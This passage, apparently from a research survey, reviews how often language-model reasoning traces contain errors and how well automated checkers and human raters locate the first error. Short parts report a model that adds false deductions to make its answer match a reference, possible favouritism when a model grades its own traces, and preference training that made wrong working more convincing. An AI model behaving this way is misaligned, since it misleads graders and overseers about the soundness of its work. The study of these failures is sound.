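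*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports much milder effects on other tasks. Models carried 33.5% of early errors and 22.5% of late ones through their reasoning, and bypassed or corrected the rest. If they made no other mistakes, r would be about two thirds for early errors and more than three quarters for late ones.

Difficulty mattered more than position. Among late errors with three or four steps remaining, models carried through 4.8% of them on GSM8K, 25.9% on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of many subjects) and 38.1% on BBH (a set of harder reasoning tasks). A value of r measured on one set of problems is therefore a poor guide to r on another.

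Recovery can matter even more for agents, whose runs are longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a run that can be clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing. Over 100 steps, the chance of making no error at all is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid failure. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% of runs avoid failure, even though the error rate in clean runs is the same. The parameters are invented, so the model illustrates how much recovery could matter but doesn't measure how often real agents recover.

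### Where first errors fall

Most first errors come early. In ProcessBench, many fall within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, and between the second and sixth steps on the two olympiad sets. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) analysed mathematical reasoning by 14 models and found a peak at steps 3 to 5.

First errors can cluster in the early steps even when the per-step error rate is constant. At a constant rate of 10%, 100 long traces would produce ten first errors at step 1, nine at step 2 and only about four at step 10, because fewer traces would still be error-free by then. Short traces add to the effect because they have no late steps where an error could occur.

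A peak in first errors at steps 3 to 5 is more informative, because it means the error rate rose over the opening steps. The number of traces still running without an error can only shrink, so a constant rate would produce the most first errors at step 1. One likely reason for the rise is that models often begin by restating the problem or setting up notation, which leaves little to get wrong. In Hard2Verify, all three models also tended to start correctly and go wrong after a few steps, although those counts include errors inherited from earlier steps.

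Agent runs show a similar pattern. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When, and mark the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. Again, a constant error rate could produce this pattern. At 10% per step over 33 steps, about the median length of their runs by human-designed agent teams, half of the flawed runs would have their first error in roughly the first fifth.

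A pooled rate can also fall when no individual rate does. In the earlier example with first-error rates of 1% and 20%, the average across traces is 10.5% at step 1. By step 10, most traces on the hard problems already contain an error, and the rate among the traces still free of errors is only 3.4%. A researcher could easily mistake this drop for models becoming more accurate at later steps. Separating the two explanations requires many traces for each problem, or an experiment that controls the preceding steps.

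### What happens over long tasks

Sinha and colleagues ran such an experiment. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, and then one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any errors came from carrying out the steps.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. That implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, much higher than its error rate on the first step.

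This measure already leaves out inherited errors, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. To find out why accuracy fell, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors and tested the model again at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. This bears directly on the product formula, because the first-error rate applies only when all earlier steps were sound, and for these models that rate rose with length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a wholly sound trace, but it makes further root errors more likely after the first.

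Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of their training or because their earlier reasoning was removed from the history. The task is artificial, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to mathematics or ordinary agent work.

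Wang, Wen and colleagues cite similar evidence from real tasks. In one programming agent, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of this gap may be because hard tasks cause both the first failure and the later ones.

Some models had very low error rates in 2025. In another version of the adding task, where models received all the words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If the error rate per step was constant and the models never repaired a mistake, these lengths imply about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude.

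In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found that accuracy fell faster than it would with a constant error rate per move. They gave GPT-4o puzzles that required rearranging items through a series of exact moves. It solved 78% of puzzles that needed at least 10 moves and 34% of those that needed at least 30. With a constant error rate, it would have solved 0.78³, or 47%, of the longer ones. The results imply an average error rate of 2.5% per move over the first ten moves and 4.1% over the next twenty.

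Guo and colleagues fit an error rate that rises by about 0.1 percentage points with each move. They estimated it from overall accuracy at each puzzle length rather than from individual steps, so it also depends on other differences between longer and shorter puzzles. For example, a model may take more moves beyond the minimum on longer puzzles. Whatever the cause, extrapolating GPT-4o's results from ten-move puzzles to thirty-move puzzles would have overestimated its accuracy by 13 percentage points.

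In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues kept the per-step error rate stable by limiting the model's input. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, and made a separate model call for each move. Each call included only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The error rate per move barely changed as the number of disks grew, although each extra disk doubles the length of the solution.

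A stable rate was still not enough for the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. With one error in 1,000 moves, the chance of a perfect solution would be practically zero. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled several answers for each move and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of any other. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, and all wrong votes agree with each other, the chance of accepting the right move with a lead of k votes is:

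1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, this lowers the error rate to about one in a billion, and the product formula then gives a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle without an error. The calculation assumes that votes on the same move are independent. In practice, errors recurred on a few moves, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The system still made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini.

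## How well automated checkers find the first error

Measuring a first-error rate requires finding the first error in each trace, which people do slowly. A checker, a model that judges steps, is much faster, but its mistakes affect the measured rate.

### From a trace to a step number

A process reward model gives each step a score. To locate the first error, a researcher sets a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it. If no step does, the result is "no error". Suppose such a model scores the five steps of bakery trace C, where the wrong subtraction is in step 3, as 0.97, 0.91, 0.38, 0.22 and 0.61. A threshold of 0.5 correctly picks out step 3, a threshold of 0.3 picks out step 4, and a threshold of 0.2 finds no error.

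A prompted language model can locate the first error without a threshold. It receives the problem and the numbered steps, writes out its checks, and ends with the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. A researcher can also ask it whether each step is correct and take the first "no" as the first error.

### The harmonic-mean score

Let a be the share of flawed traces for which the checker names exactly the right step, and b the share of sound traces that it passes. Zheng and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean:

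score = 2ab / (a + b)

The score is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on sound traces and its accuracy on flawed ones, so a checker that passes everything scores zero. A checker that is right on 90% of sound traces and 10% of flawed ones scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 18%, although the ordinary average is 50%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was similarly lopsided on OlympiadBench, where it passed 91.7% of sound solutions and located the error in 7.7% of flawed ones, for a score of 14.2%.

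Zheng and colleagues call this score F1. Pandit and colleagues call it balanced F1, because the usual F1 combines different quantities. They also treat 50 as a random guesser's score, which makes sense for yes-or-no verdicts but not for locating an error. A guesser that answers "no error" half the time and otherwise picks one of nine steps at random would score about 10.

### ProcessBench in 2024

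The next table gives scores for six of the checkers that Zheng and colleagues tested in December 2024. The last three are process reward models.

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
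| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

The comparison between QwQ and GPT-4o is uneven because QwQ's scores come from a majority vote over eight answers, while GPT-4o's come from a single answer. When QwQ gave a single answer, always choosing the most probable next token, it averaged 49.1.

Process reward models did worst on the olympiad problems, and a badly chosen threshold explains little of this. Zheng and colleagues had set the Skywork threshold on GSM8K, but choosing the best one for each problem set raised the OlympiadBench score only from 22.9 to 27.1. They attributed more of the poor performance to the training labels. The Math-Shepherd method labels a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. On hard problems, flawed steps often lead to right answers, so the method can label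 them as good. Zheng and colleagues trained their own process reward model on PRM800K's human labels, and it had the highest average score of the six they tested.

### The drop on Hard2Verify

In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large process reward model, scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. The prompted model Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it located the first error in only two of the 158 flawed solutions.

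The published percentages imply that the Qwen model's score comes from only 18 sound and 82 flawed solutions, probably because the researchers used the rest to set its threshold. Even with so small a sample, the drop is too large to be due to chance. The model found 28% of first errors, so its score would have been only 44 even if it had marked all 18 sound solutions correct.

Harder mathematics is one possible cause, but there are others. Stronger models wrote the Hard2Verify solutions, so their mistakes may be subtler. The marking rules also fail steps that lack a justification, and a checker that looks only for false statements would pass many of them.

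### Right about the solution, wrong about the step

GPT-5 was the best checker in the study. It scored 89.5 at judging whether a whole solution was sound, 85.8 at judging individual steps and 69.7 at locating the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5, 83.1 and 52.5 on the same tasks.

In a hypothetical nine-step solution, the first error is in step 4, and every later step inherits it. A checker that passes step 4 and flags steps 5 to 9 is right to reject the solution and labels eight of the nine steps correctly, but it places the first error at step 5 instead of step 4. A checker can also reject a flawed solution because it wrongly flags a sound step before the first error. Even a checker that flagged each step at random with a 10% chance would reject 61% of nine-step solutions.

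Part of GPT-5's gap comes from the prompt. It scored 69.7 when asked directly for the first wrong step, but 75.7 when it labeled each step and Pandit and colleagues took the first one it marked wrong. The second method also raised Gemini's score from 52.5 to 62.8, but it lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6, so the better prompt depends on the checker.

Their published scores also make it possible to work out what happened to each solution when the checkers labelled every step:

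| Checker | Flawed: right step | Flawed: wrong step | Flawed: passed | Sound: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 107 | 41 | 10 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | 62 | 15 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 81 | 45 | 32 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38 | 55 | 65 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 22 | 126 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | 20 | 132 | 1 |

Each row covers 158 flawed and 42 sound solutions. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the flawed ones but misplaced the first error in 41 of those, more than a quarter. Some of these may be reasonable disagreements, since the ProcessBench experts often chose different steps as the first error in the same flawed solution.

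Newer models show a similar gap between giving a verdict and supporting it. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99% when it only had to say whether a proof was correct, but 74% when it also had to explain in a structured form why a correct proof works. GPT-5.2 fell from 97% to 82%.

### Why weak checkers pass nearly every step

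The checkers in the bottom two rows of the table rarely reject a step. GPT-4.1 passed 98% of correct steps but caught only 14% of wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking of checkers roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a checker needs a minimum level of that ability. A false step in a competition proof usually looks plausible, and a model that can't do the mathematics is unlikely to reject it. For example, Seed-OSS-36B accepted a general claim that the solution had shown to hold at only one point.

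Some checkers also miss errors they should be able to catch. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines failed checks by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model missed an error, it tended to repeat the faulty working instead of recalculating. In one case, it accepted a solution that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, although the correct result is x + 59.

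Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model's verdict was set before it wrote the check. To test this, they recorded its internal activations just before it discussed a wrong step, and computed the average difference between cases where it went on to reject the step and cases where it accepted it. They then added this difference to the activations during new checks. On MATH problems, the model accepted up to a third fewer flawed solutions, and in the example above it now did the sum and found the error. This supports the idea that the verdict is partly fixed in advance. But applying the change to every solution also produced more false alarms, much as a higher threshold does for a process reward model.

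Some weak checkers are too strict rather than too lenient. On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B passed only 2.7% of the error-free solutions, so its low score of 5.1 comes from rejecting almost everything.

### Whether a reference solution helps

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, September 2025) tested whether a checker does better when it can see a correct solution. Six models looked for the first wrong step in 1,002 wrong solutions to primary-school problems and 2,077 wrong solutions from PRM800K.

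Access to the reference solution raised accuracy for five of the six models, by 7 to 12 percentage points on the primary-school problems and by 4 to 15 on the harder PRM800K problems. GPT-4o went from 54.5% to 63.6% on the primary-school problems and from 39.3% to 43.7% on PRM800K. These gains are useful, but GPT-4o is still not a reliable checker, since it misplaced more than a third of errors in primary-school arithmetic even with the correct solution provided.

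The reference solution may use a different method from the wrong one. In one example, the wrong solution has six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference has three steps and no unknown. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first rewrite the reference to follow the wrong solution's method. Llama 3 70B reached 61.3% on the primary-school problems with the rewritten reference, 49.5% with the original reference and 42.5% with neither. For GPT-4o, the rewritten reference added one point on those problems and almost six on PRM800K.

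Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in solving problems, was the exception. On the primary-school set, its accuracy fell from 45.0% to 30.4% with the reference and to 19.1% with its own corrected version. The model often left the original error in place and added false deductions later to make the final answer match.

Across all the models, whether a model could solve a problem only weakly predicted whether it would find the error in someone else's attempt. This is compatible with Pandit and colleagues' observation, which compares different models rather than different problems within one model. The experiment used models from 2024. It also included no sound solutions, so it can't show whether a reference leads checkers to reject valid but unfamiliar methods.

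### The same test in 2023 and 2026

Tyen and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could not reliably find mistakes even in BIG-Bench Mistake, where people almost always agree on the mistakes. GPT-4 was the most accurate overall, at 52.9%. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test with models trained to reason at length.

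| Task | GPT-4, whole trace at once | GPT-4, best of three methods | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| Shuffled objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 78.3% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Bracket matching | 17.1% | 44.3% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

Von Recum and colleagues compare the new models with the first column, which overstates the progress on some tasks. Tyen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about each step in a separate call, with or without written reasoning, and one of these methods was often much better. On shuffled objects, one reached 90.7%, within two points of o3, but it scored only 10.3% on logical deduction, and no single method worked well on every task. The gains on arithmetic and bracket matching are large compared with any of the GPT-4 methods, and the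 newer models achieved them without the three worked examples that GPT-4 received.

These figures are plain accuracies, and 79% to 98% of the traces contain a mistake, depending on the task, so they are a poor measure of how often checkers raise false alarms. Asking about each step separately gives a checker more chances to raise a false alarm, and in the 2023 tests it made checkers reject more sound traces.

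### Scores in 2026

The newest Hard2Verify scores for leading models come from the August 2026 study by Wang, Singh and colleagues, and cover only individual steps. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with Pandit and colleagues' prompt, about the same as GPT-5's score the year before. With Wang, Singh and colleagues' more detailed prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5.

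Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 in 2025 with an earlier prompt. Under the new prompt, a model must leave out any defect it can't describe precisely, so it may omit real errors. The newer Gemini's lower score therefore doesn't show that it is a worse checker. GPT-5.4's score fell only slightly when the prompt changed, but Wang, Singh and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the other models.

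They also found a cheap way to improve a weaker checker. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b each listed defects independently and then debated them. Together they scored 82.3, 13 points above the best single copy. Checking all 200 solutions this way cost about $12, compared with $79 for a single pass by Opus 4.6. Most of the gain came from pooling the lists, since different copies found different errors. A majority vote on each step did worse because the copies rarely flagged exactly the same steps.

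On the long traces in DeltaBench, GPT-5.4 scored 61.8 and the three copies scored 61.5. Checkers that do well on finished proofs can therefore be much less reliable on the reasoning that precedes those proofs.

None of these studies improves on GPT-5's 2025 result for locating the first error on Hard2Verify. The 2026 scores are for smaller models. Zhou and colleagues raised the score of FARE-20B, an open model trained as a checker, from 41.5 to 51.1 by adjusting its activations only where its verdict seemed likely to be wrong.

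*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a checker that judges whole proofs. It reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. The checker scored 82.1 on the benchmark's own measure and clearly outperformed GPT-5.5. This rule is useful where accepting a flawed proof would do serious harm, but, as with IneqMath's four step checks, each extra reading is another chance to reject a sound proof.

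### Choosing a checker

Benchmark scores are enough to shortlist checkers. The next step is to collect traces from the model to be graded, on the kind of problems it will face, and have people mark the first errors. With 100 flawed and 100 sound traces, the sampling error in a checker's accuracy on each group is at most about ten percentage points. Any threshold or prompt should be chosen beforehand on other traces. Zhou and colleagues found that prompts tuned for one benchmark did not transfer well to another.

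A checker's accuracy on one model's traces is a poor guide to its accuracy on another's. The checker in *AndroidFlux* (2026), which looks for the first error when an agent operates a phone, found 70.1% of first errors in one model's runs and 37.8% in another's. In Hard2Verify, checkers caught errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions and least easily in Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The test should measure separately how often the checker passes a flawed trace, rejects a flawed trace at the wrong step, and raises a false alarm on a sound trace. *FaithSieve* (2026), which is about locating errors in proofs, similarly reports the accuracy of the verdict separately from accuracy in locating the exact step. Someone who wants to repair bad traces, rather than only discard them, needs to know how often the checker picks the wrong step.

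As with Ren and colleagues' shortcut detector, false alarms matter most when flawed traces are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 right-answer traces are flawed, and a checker has GPT-5's rates on Hard2Verify, catching 94% of flawed solutions and rejecting 14% of sound ones. It will flag about 94 flawed traces and 129 sound ones, so most of its flags will be wrong. With both error rates known, the true share of flawed traces can still be estimated:

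flawed share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the miss rate is the share of flawed traces that the checker passes. With unrounded rates, the checker flags 22.2% of the traces, and the formula recovers the original 10%. The correction works only if the checker's error rates were measured on similar traces, which is another reason to test the checker on traces from the model being graded.

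A model should not grade its own traces unless a different checker also grades them. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. Gemini's errors are probably harder to spot, since GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's grades alone could not have shown whether the cause was harder errors or favouritism. The same caution applies after training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a test as circular if the final judge comes from the same model family as the judge that supplied the training reward.

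## Grading whole traces: what raters miss and what their grades teach

There are three common ways to grade a reasoning trace. A rater can check only the final answer, give one verdict on all the steps, or read up to the first error and record where it is. The next table applies each method to the four bakery traces, assuming the rater makes no mistakes.

| Method | A: sound | B: right answer, swapped fractions | C: one slip | D: three mistakes | Work |
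|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Almost none |
| One verdict on the steps | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | A careful reading |
| First error | None | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 1 | A careful reading, plus disputes about the step |

The answer check can't separate sound traces from flawed ones that reach the same result. A single verdict on the steps can, but it gives B the same fail as C and D even though B's answer is right. A first-error label doesn't show whether the answer is right either, or how serious the error is. Because the answer check takes so little work, it makes sense to combine it with one of the other two methods, which sorts every trace into one of the four cells.

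Reading a trace takes much longer when the problem is hard. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that people took about a minute to check a four-to-seven-step solution to a primary-school problem. Hard2Verify's annotators took 90 minutes on average to check a solution to an olympiad-level problem.

A rater who fails a trace has usually found an error, so naming the step takes little extra reading. But raters disagree much more about which step is wrong than about the verdict. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators graded 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on the final answer, 85.9% on whether the solution contained an error, and 43.4% on the exact step where the error occurred. ProcessBench's experts had similar trouble agreeing on the step.

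### What a failing grade does to sound steps

When developers train on grades, a failing grade counts against every step in the trace. DeepSeek's method scores each trace relative to its group. With an answer check, every step in bakery traces A and B gets +1, and every step in C and D gets −1.

Traces A and C take the same correct second step (two thirds of 90 is 60), so that step receives both +1 and −1, which cancel out. The wrong second step in B (half of 90 is 45) receives +1. In this group, training on answers reinforces the wrong step and has no net effect on the correct one.

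Grading the steps correctly would pass only A, giving it +1.73 and the other three traces −0.58 each. The correct second step would receive +1.15 in total and the wrong one −0.58. Trace C's sound opening would still be penalized within C, but A's reward would outweigh the penalty. The main risk is to sound steps that appear mostly in failed traces. An unusual but valid approach to a hard problem could be penalized this way if the model starts it well many times before finishing it once.

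Failed traces contain many correct steps. In Hard2Verify, about 47% of the steps in flawed solutions were correct, assuming those solutions were of average length.

*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a training method that protects these steps. A process reward model looks for the first wrong step in a failed trace, and the steps before it receive a partial reward, whose size the developer sets. The method depends on locating the first error correctly. If the reward model places it one step too late, the method rewards the mistake itself. Even GPT-5 misplaced more than a quarter of the first errors in the Hard2Verify solutions it rejected.

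### Training on answers and on steps in 2022

Uesato and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of the two kinds of training, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the primary-school math problems in GSM8K. Some of their systems started from a prompt with five worked examples. Others started from a version of the model trained to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions, and that training is already a form of feedback on steps.

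Most systems then went through several rounds of further training. In each round, the model wrote many candidate solutions, a procedure selected some of them, and the model trained on the selection. The simplest procedure kept solutions with the right answer. The others used one of two reward models to choose:

- The answer-trained reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right.
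- The step-trained reward model learned from human labels to predict whether all the steps so far were correct. The labels covered 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions.

For the test, each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and submitted one, chosen by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. Raters then read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten systems, with two raters per solution. They saw a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. To qualify, raters had to mark at least three of four solutions correctly in a screening test, which 21 of 91 candidates passed.

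The table shows seven of the ten systems. The lower end of each range in brackets is the share that both raters failed, and the upper end is the share that at least one rater failed.

| Starting point | Training selected by | Submission chosen by | Flawed share of right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right answer | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | No further training | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) | 22.3% |
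| Five examples | Right answer | Answer-trained model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) | 16.6% |
| Five examples | Answer-trained model | Answer-trained model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) | 13.8% |
| Human solutions | Right answer | Answer-trained model | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained model | Answer-trained model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) | 12.7% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained model | Step-trained model | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) | 12.9% |

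Uesato and colleagues mainly compare the error rates of their best system trained directly on right answers (12.4%) and their best system trained on steps (3.8%). The step-trained system does better whether a solution counts as flawed when one rater objects or only when both do, but when both must object, the comparison is between roughly four flawed solutions and one.

The two systems differ in more than the reward, because only the second learned from human solutions. Another system that learned from human solutions and then trained directly on right answers had an error rate of 3.7%. Uesato and colleagues overlook this result when they call 12.4% the best for such training. Their broader conclusion, that low error rates require step feedback or a good imitation of it, still holds. But the results don't show that rewarding steps is better than rewarding answers once a model has learned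 from human solutions.

The results for the system in the first row depend heavily on the raters, who disagreed on 23.8% of its solutions. Both raters failed only a quarter of the solutions that at least one of them failed. Over the whole evaluation, raters agreed on 87% of verdicts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.34 because most solutions were sound and raters would often have agreed by chance.

On the training solutions, where raters had to find the first wrong step, agreement was 92% and kappa was 0.915. These figures are slightly too high because Uesato and colleagues had already removed the least consistent raters, but the contrast is still large. They attribute it to the mix of right and wrong final answers, since solutions with wrong answers often contain an obvious mistake, while errors in solutions with right answers can be subtle. Some flags were also plainly wrong, such as when one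 rater failed a solution because of a blank line before the final answer.

### A reward model that learned more than its labels

Uesato and colleagues also found that the predictions of a reward model trained on answer labels matched human step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels themselves only 77% of the time, which counts in favour of answer labels.

Part of this follows from how answer labels work. If an error at step 4 makes the final answer wrong, the answer label is "incorrect" at every step, including the three sound steps before the error. A model that reads only the first step would reasonably predict success, which agrees with the step label. But the pattern also held at the last step, where the two labels differ only when the answer is right and the working is flawed. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the reward model than working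 out the answer.

Among systems that started from five examples, replacing the right-answer filter with the answer-trained reward model lowered the flawed share from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human step labels.

The same approach would probably work less well on olympiad problems, where flawed steps often lead to right answers, and Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising.

### What a flag means when errors are rare

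Suppose 30 of 100 traces with right answers are flawed, and a rater misses 39% of the flawed traces and wrongly flags 17% of the sound ones. Ren and colleagues' shortcut detector had these two error rates when compared with experts. The next table shows the expected results for 30 flawed traces and for 3.

| | 30 of 100 flawed | 3 of 100 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces flagged | 18.3 | 1.8 |
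| Sound traces flagged | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| Share of flags that are false | 39% | 90% |
| Traces accepted | 69.8 | 81.7 |
| Flawed traces among those accepted | 11.7 (17%) | 1.2 (1.4%) |

In the first case, the rater accepts about 70 traces, about 12 of them flawed, and about 4 in 10 flags are false. In the second case, the rater is just as careful but flags 18% of traces, six times the share that are actually flawed, and 9 in 10 flags are false.

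A flag is therefore worth acting on when the problem is hard, but needs a second check when the problem is easy. Acceptance is more reliable on easy problems. An accepted trace is very likely to be sound when errors are rare, but one in six accepted traces is flawed when 30% of all traces are.

More raters help, depending on how one combines their verdicts. The next table assumes that raters make their mistakes independently.

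| Rule for flagging a trace | Flawed traces caught | Sound traces flagged | False flags, 30% flawed | False flags, 3% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 61% | 17% | 39% | 90% |
| Either of two | 85% | 31% | 46% | 92% |
| Both of two | 37% | 3% | 15% | 72% |
| At least two of three | 66% | 8% | 21% | 79% |

A majority vote among three raters more than halves the false alarms but catches few additional errors. Real raters tend to find the same things difficult, so the gains would be smaller in practice.

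Two raters' agreement alone isn't enough to determine the true rate of flawed solutions. The 7.9% to 31.7% range from 2022 would arise, to within rounding, if 8% of the solutions were flawed and each rater caught 88% of them but wrongly flagged 14% of the sound ones. It would also arise if 50% were flawed and each rater missed 60% of them but never flagged a sound one. To tell these cases apart, someone has to determine which disputed solutions are flawed or test the raters on solutions whose flaws are already known.

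### Experiments on what raters see

No published experiment seems to have had people grade the same traces both as a whole and step by step, or grade the steps both with and without knowing the right answer, though two studies come close.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge whether answers to competition problems were right. Each student judged eight answers without the model's written working and eight with it. Their judgements were correct 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it. With about 150 judgements in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the working clearly didn't help much.

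Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues instead tested the way solutions are displayed. Their 125 participants each reviewed ten solutions to primary-school problems, decided whether each solution was right and, if it wasn't, named the faulty step. The study used 500 solutions, 450 of which contained a planted error.

| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time, with highlighted numbers | 80.6% | about 60 |
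| Lines of pseudo-code | 82.5% | about 60 |
| Graph linking the quantities | 85.6% | 57.9 |

Showing one step at a time may help people find errors, but that display also added colours and a summary of the problem, which may explain part of the benefit. The pool also contained too few sound solutions for the scores to be a good measure of false alarms.

The best evidence on how knowing the right answer affects grading comes from models. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in their 237 physics solutions, with and without a reference answer. When the models had the reference answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error, the share flagged fell from about 52% to 44%. With so few solutions, the fall could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the improvement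 seen on wrong answers.

The headline score, which averages the models' accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, doesn't show this difference. It rose from 63.7% to 79.6% when the models were given the reference answer. A program that only compared each solution's final answer with the reference answer would have scored 88.8%.

In a second experiment, the team gave seven of the models a false reference answer. When it matched the solution's wrong answer, the share of solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a model working without a reference had located the error at exactly the right step. The same model passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the matching false reference, and in 2 when given the true answer.

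Giving models an incorrect reference answer also made them report errors in sound solutions. The rate of flagged solutions rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags blamed a reasoning step rather than the final answer. A model that names a faulty step therefore hasn't necessarily judged that step on its merits. A reference answer may influence people less, but the annotators who labelled PRM800K and ProcessBench also knew the right answer.

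### What rewards for reasoning have achieved

Grades on whole responses can train a model to be convincing. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong GSM8K answers that model raters had accepted before seeing the working. Once the raters saw working from an early version of the Tulu 3.1 8B model, they rejected 71.7% of these answers. After the model was trained on which of two responses a judge preferred, they rejected 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the model's working more fluent, including the working behind wrong answers.

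A whole-trace grade can also reward sound steps if its criteria cover them. In Mang and colleagues' training experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each problem and used it to score sample solutions. A small reward model learned to reproduce those scores and then supplied the reward for training a four-billion-parameter model. The team compared this model with the answer-trained model whose flaws they had classified.

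Verified pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was 26.7% after training on answers and 62.6% after training on marking schemes. This metric is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had a right answer and working that Gemini accepted. Ordinary pass@1024 was also higher after training on marking schemes, at 83.9% compared with 57.9%. So the model trained on marking schemes reached right answers on many more problems and also justified more of those answers.

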